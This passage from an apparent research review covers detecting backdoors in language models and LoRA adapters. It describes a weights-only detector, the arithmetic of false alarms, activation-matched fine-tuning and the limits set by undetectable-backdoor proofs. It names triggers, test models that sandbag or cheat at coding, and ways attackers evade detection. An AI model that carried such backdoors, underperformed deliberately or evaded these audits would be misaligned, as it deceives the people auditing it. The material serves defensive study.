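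These results show that the weights contain enough information to find useful substitutes for the training data, but not that the selected documents were in the original dataset, since many different collections of news stories could teach a model the same topics. A document's selection would therefore be weak evidence in a copyright dispute over it.

### Sorting poisoned adapters from clean ones

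Operators of public model hubs need a quick way to decide which uploads to inspect closely. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) developed a backdoor detector for LoRA adapters, the small files that contain only the matrices B and A. They suspected that a backdoor would concentrate the weight change in fewer directions than ordinary fine-tuning does, because a backdoor is a simple link between a trigger and a response.

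The detector examines one layer and calculates the product BA for each of its four attention matrices. It describes each product by five statistics: the largest singular value, the norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values, and the kurtosis of the entries. Entropy is low when a few singular values dominate. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of their sum, the entropy is

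$$
H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i .
$$

For example, suppose one adapter has singular values (8, 1, 1) and another has (4, 3, 3). Both sets add up to 10. For the first, the largest value's share is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.64. For the second, the share is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09. The first adapter's change is more concentrated, so it would look more suspicious if the other statistics were similar.

Logistic regression combines 20 numbers per adapter, five statistics for each of four matrices, into a score between 0 and 1. The most informative statistic was kurtosis for Llama, the largest singular value's share for Qwen, and entropy for Gemma, so each model family has its own detector.

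For each family, the researchers built the detector from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified every test adapter correctly in all three families. But the poisoned adapters in both sets used the same two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", at the same poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. The result therefore shows that the detector can recognise new adapters made with known attacks, but not that it would recognise a different kind of attack or one by someone who deliberately spread the change over many directions.

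The test is also too small to show that false alarms are rare. The detector made no errors on 50 clean adapters, but the true false-alarm rate for a model family could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. It is unclear whether detectors like this work on larger models. The three base models have only two to three billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with seven billion.

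Even a low false-alarm rate matters when poisoned adapters are rare. Suppose a hub screens 10,000 adapters, ten of which are poisoned, with a detector that catches 99% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags about ten poisoned adapters and 100 clean ones, so the share of flagged adapters that are actually poisoned is

$$
\frac{0.99\times 10}{0.99\times 10+0.01\times 9{,}990}=\frac{9.9}{109.8}\approx 9\%.
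$$

At a false-alarm rate of 5.8%, the detector would wrongly flag about 580 clean adapters, and fewer than 2% of the flagged adapters would be poisoned. The rate would have to be 0.1% for about half of the flagged adapters to be poisoned. Confirming a rate that low would require testing about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

The screening is still useful because it reduces 10,000 adapters to about 110 and keeps nearly all the poisoned ones. But the hub should not delete uploads or accuse the uploaders on this evidence alone. A second test with the same error rates would leave about ten poisoned adapters and one clean one, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Another test based on singular values might fail on the same adapters, so running the flagged adapters would be a better second test.

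### Comparing a suspect with a trained imitation

Activation-matched fine-tuning is a way to test a suspect model by running it, without knowing its trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) developed it for models with about seven to nine billion parameters. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trained model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for those where their activations differ most.

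These prompts can show an auditor which topic to investigate even if none of them contains the trigger. One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different topic, and the Harry Potter group ranked first, although ordinary questions about the books do not set off the backdoor.

For eight backdoored models, the researchers scored how near the top the relevant groups ranked, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Rankings based on their cosine measure scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. The method also worked well on a model that deliberately underperforms in tests and on one trained to cheat at coding tasks. It was less successful at detecting political censorship in two Chinese models, where the scores were at most 0.54 and 0.22. Triggers that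 are arbitrary strings are also difficult to find, because no related topic leads the auditor towards them.

This approach has some advantages over reading the displacement. The clean model need not be the suspect's ancestor, and reordering the hidden neurons within a layer does not change the residual stream. Evasion also weakened the backdoor in a preliminary test, which covered only one backdoor and one way of evading the method. When Haselhorst and colleagues penalised the Harry Potter model for differing from the clean one, its backdoor worked at most 48% of the time, down from 100%, whereas Khilar's attackers lost nothing by penalising his score.

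The main disadvantage is that each suspect adapter needs its own imitation, and training one takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run. Doing this for 10,000 adapters would take a lot of computation, but it would be manageable for the 110 that a weight-based detector had flagged.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, one can build backdoors that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. No efficient detector can therefore catch every backdoor, and a clean result does not prove that a model is safe.

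The proof leaves open whether backdoors in ordinary fine-tunes can be detected. As Khilar explains, results like this one assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, and Goldwasser and colleagues' strongest result concerns simple two-layer networks. Someone who poisons training data has much less control, because the network has to learn the backdoor from examples by gradient descent. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that someone with the weights can reconstruct any trigger rule that can be learned this way. Even if Kaneko is right, existing tools may not be able to do so, and Khilar's own method failed against attackers who had only modified the training procedure.

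An auditor also cannot assume that a file on a public hub came from ordinary fine-tuning. The uploader may have edited the weights directly, even if the model card describes the file as a fine-tune.
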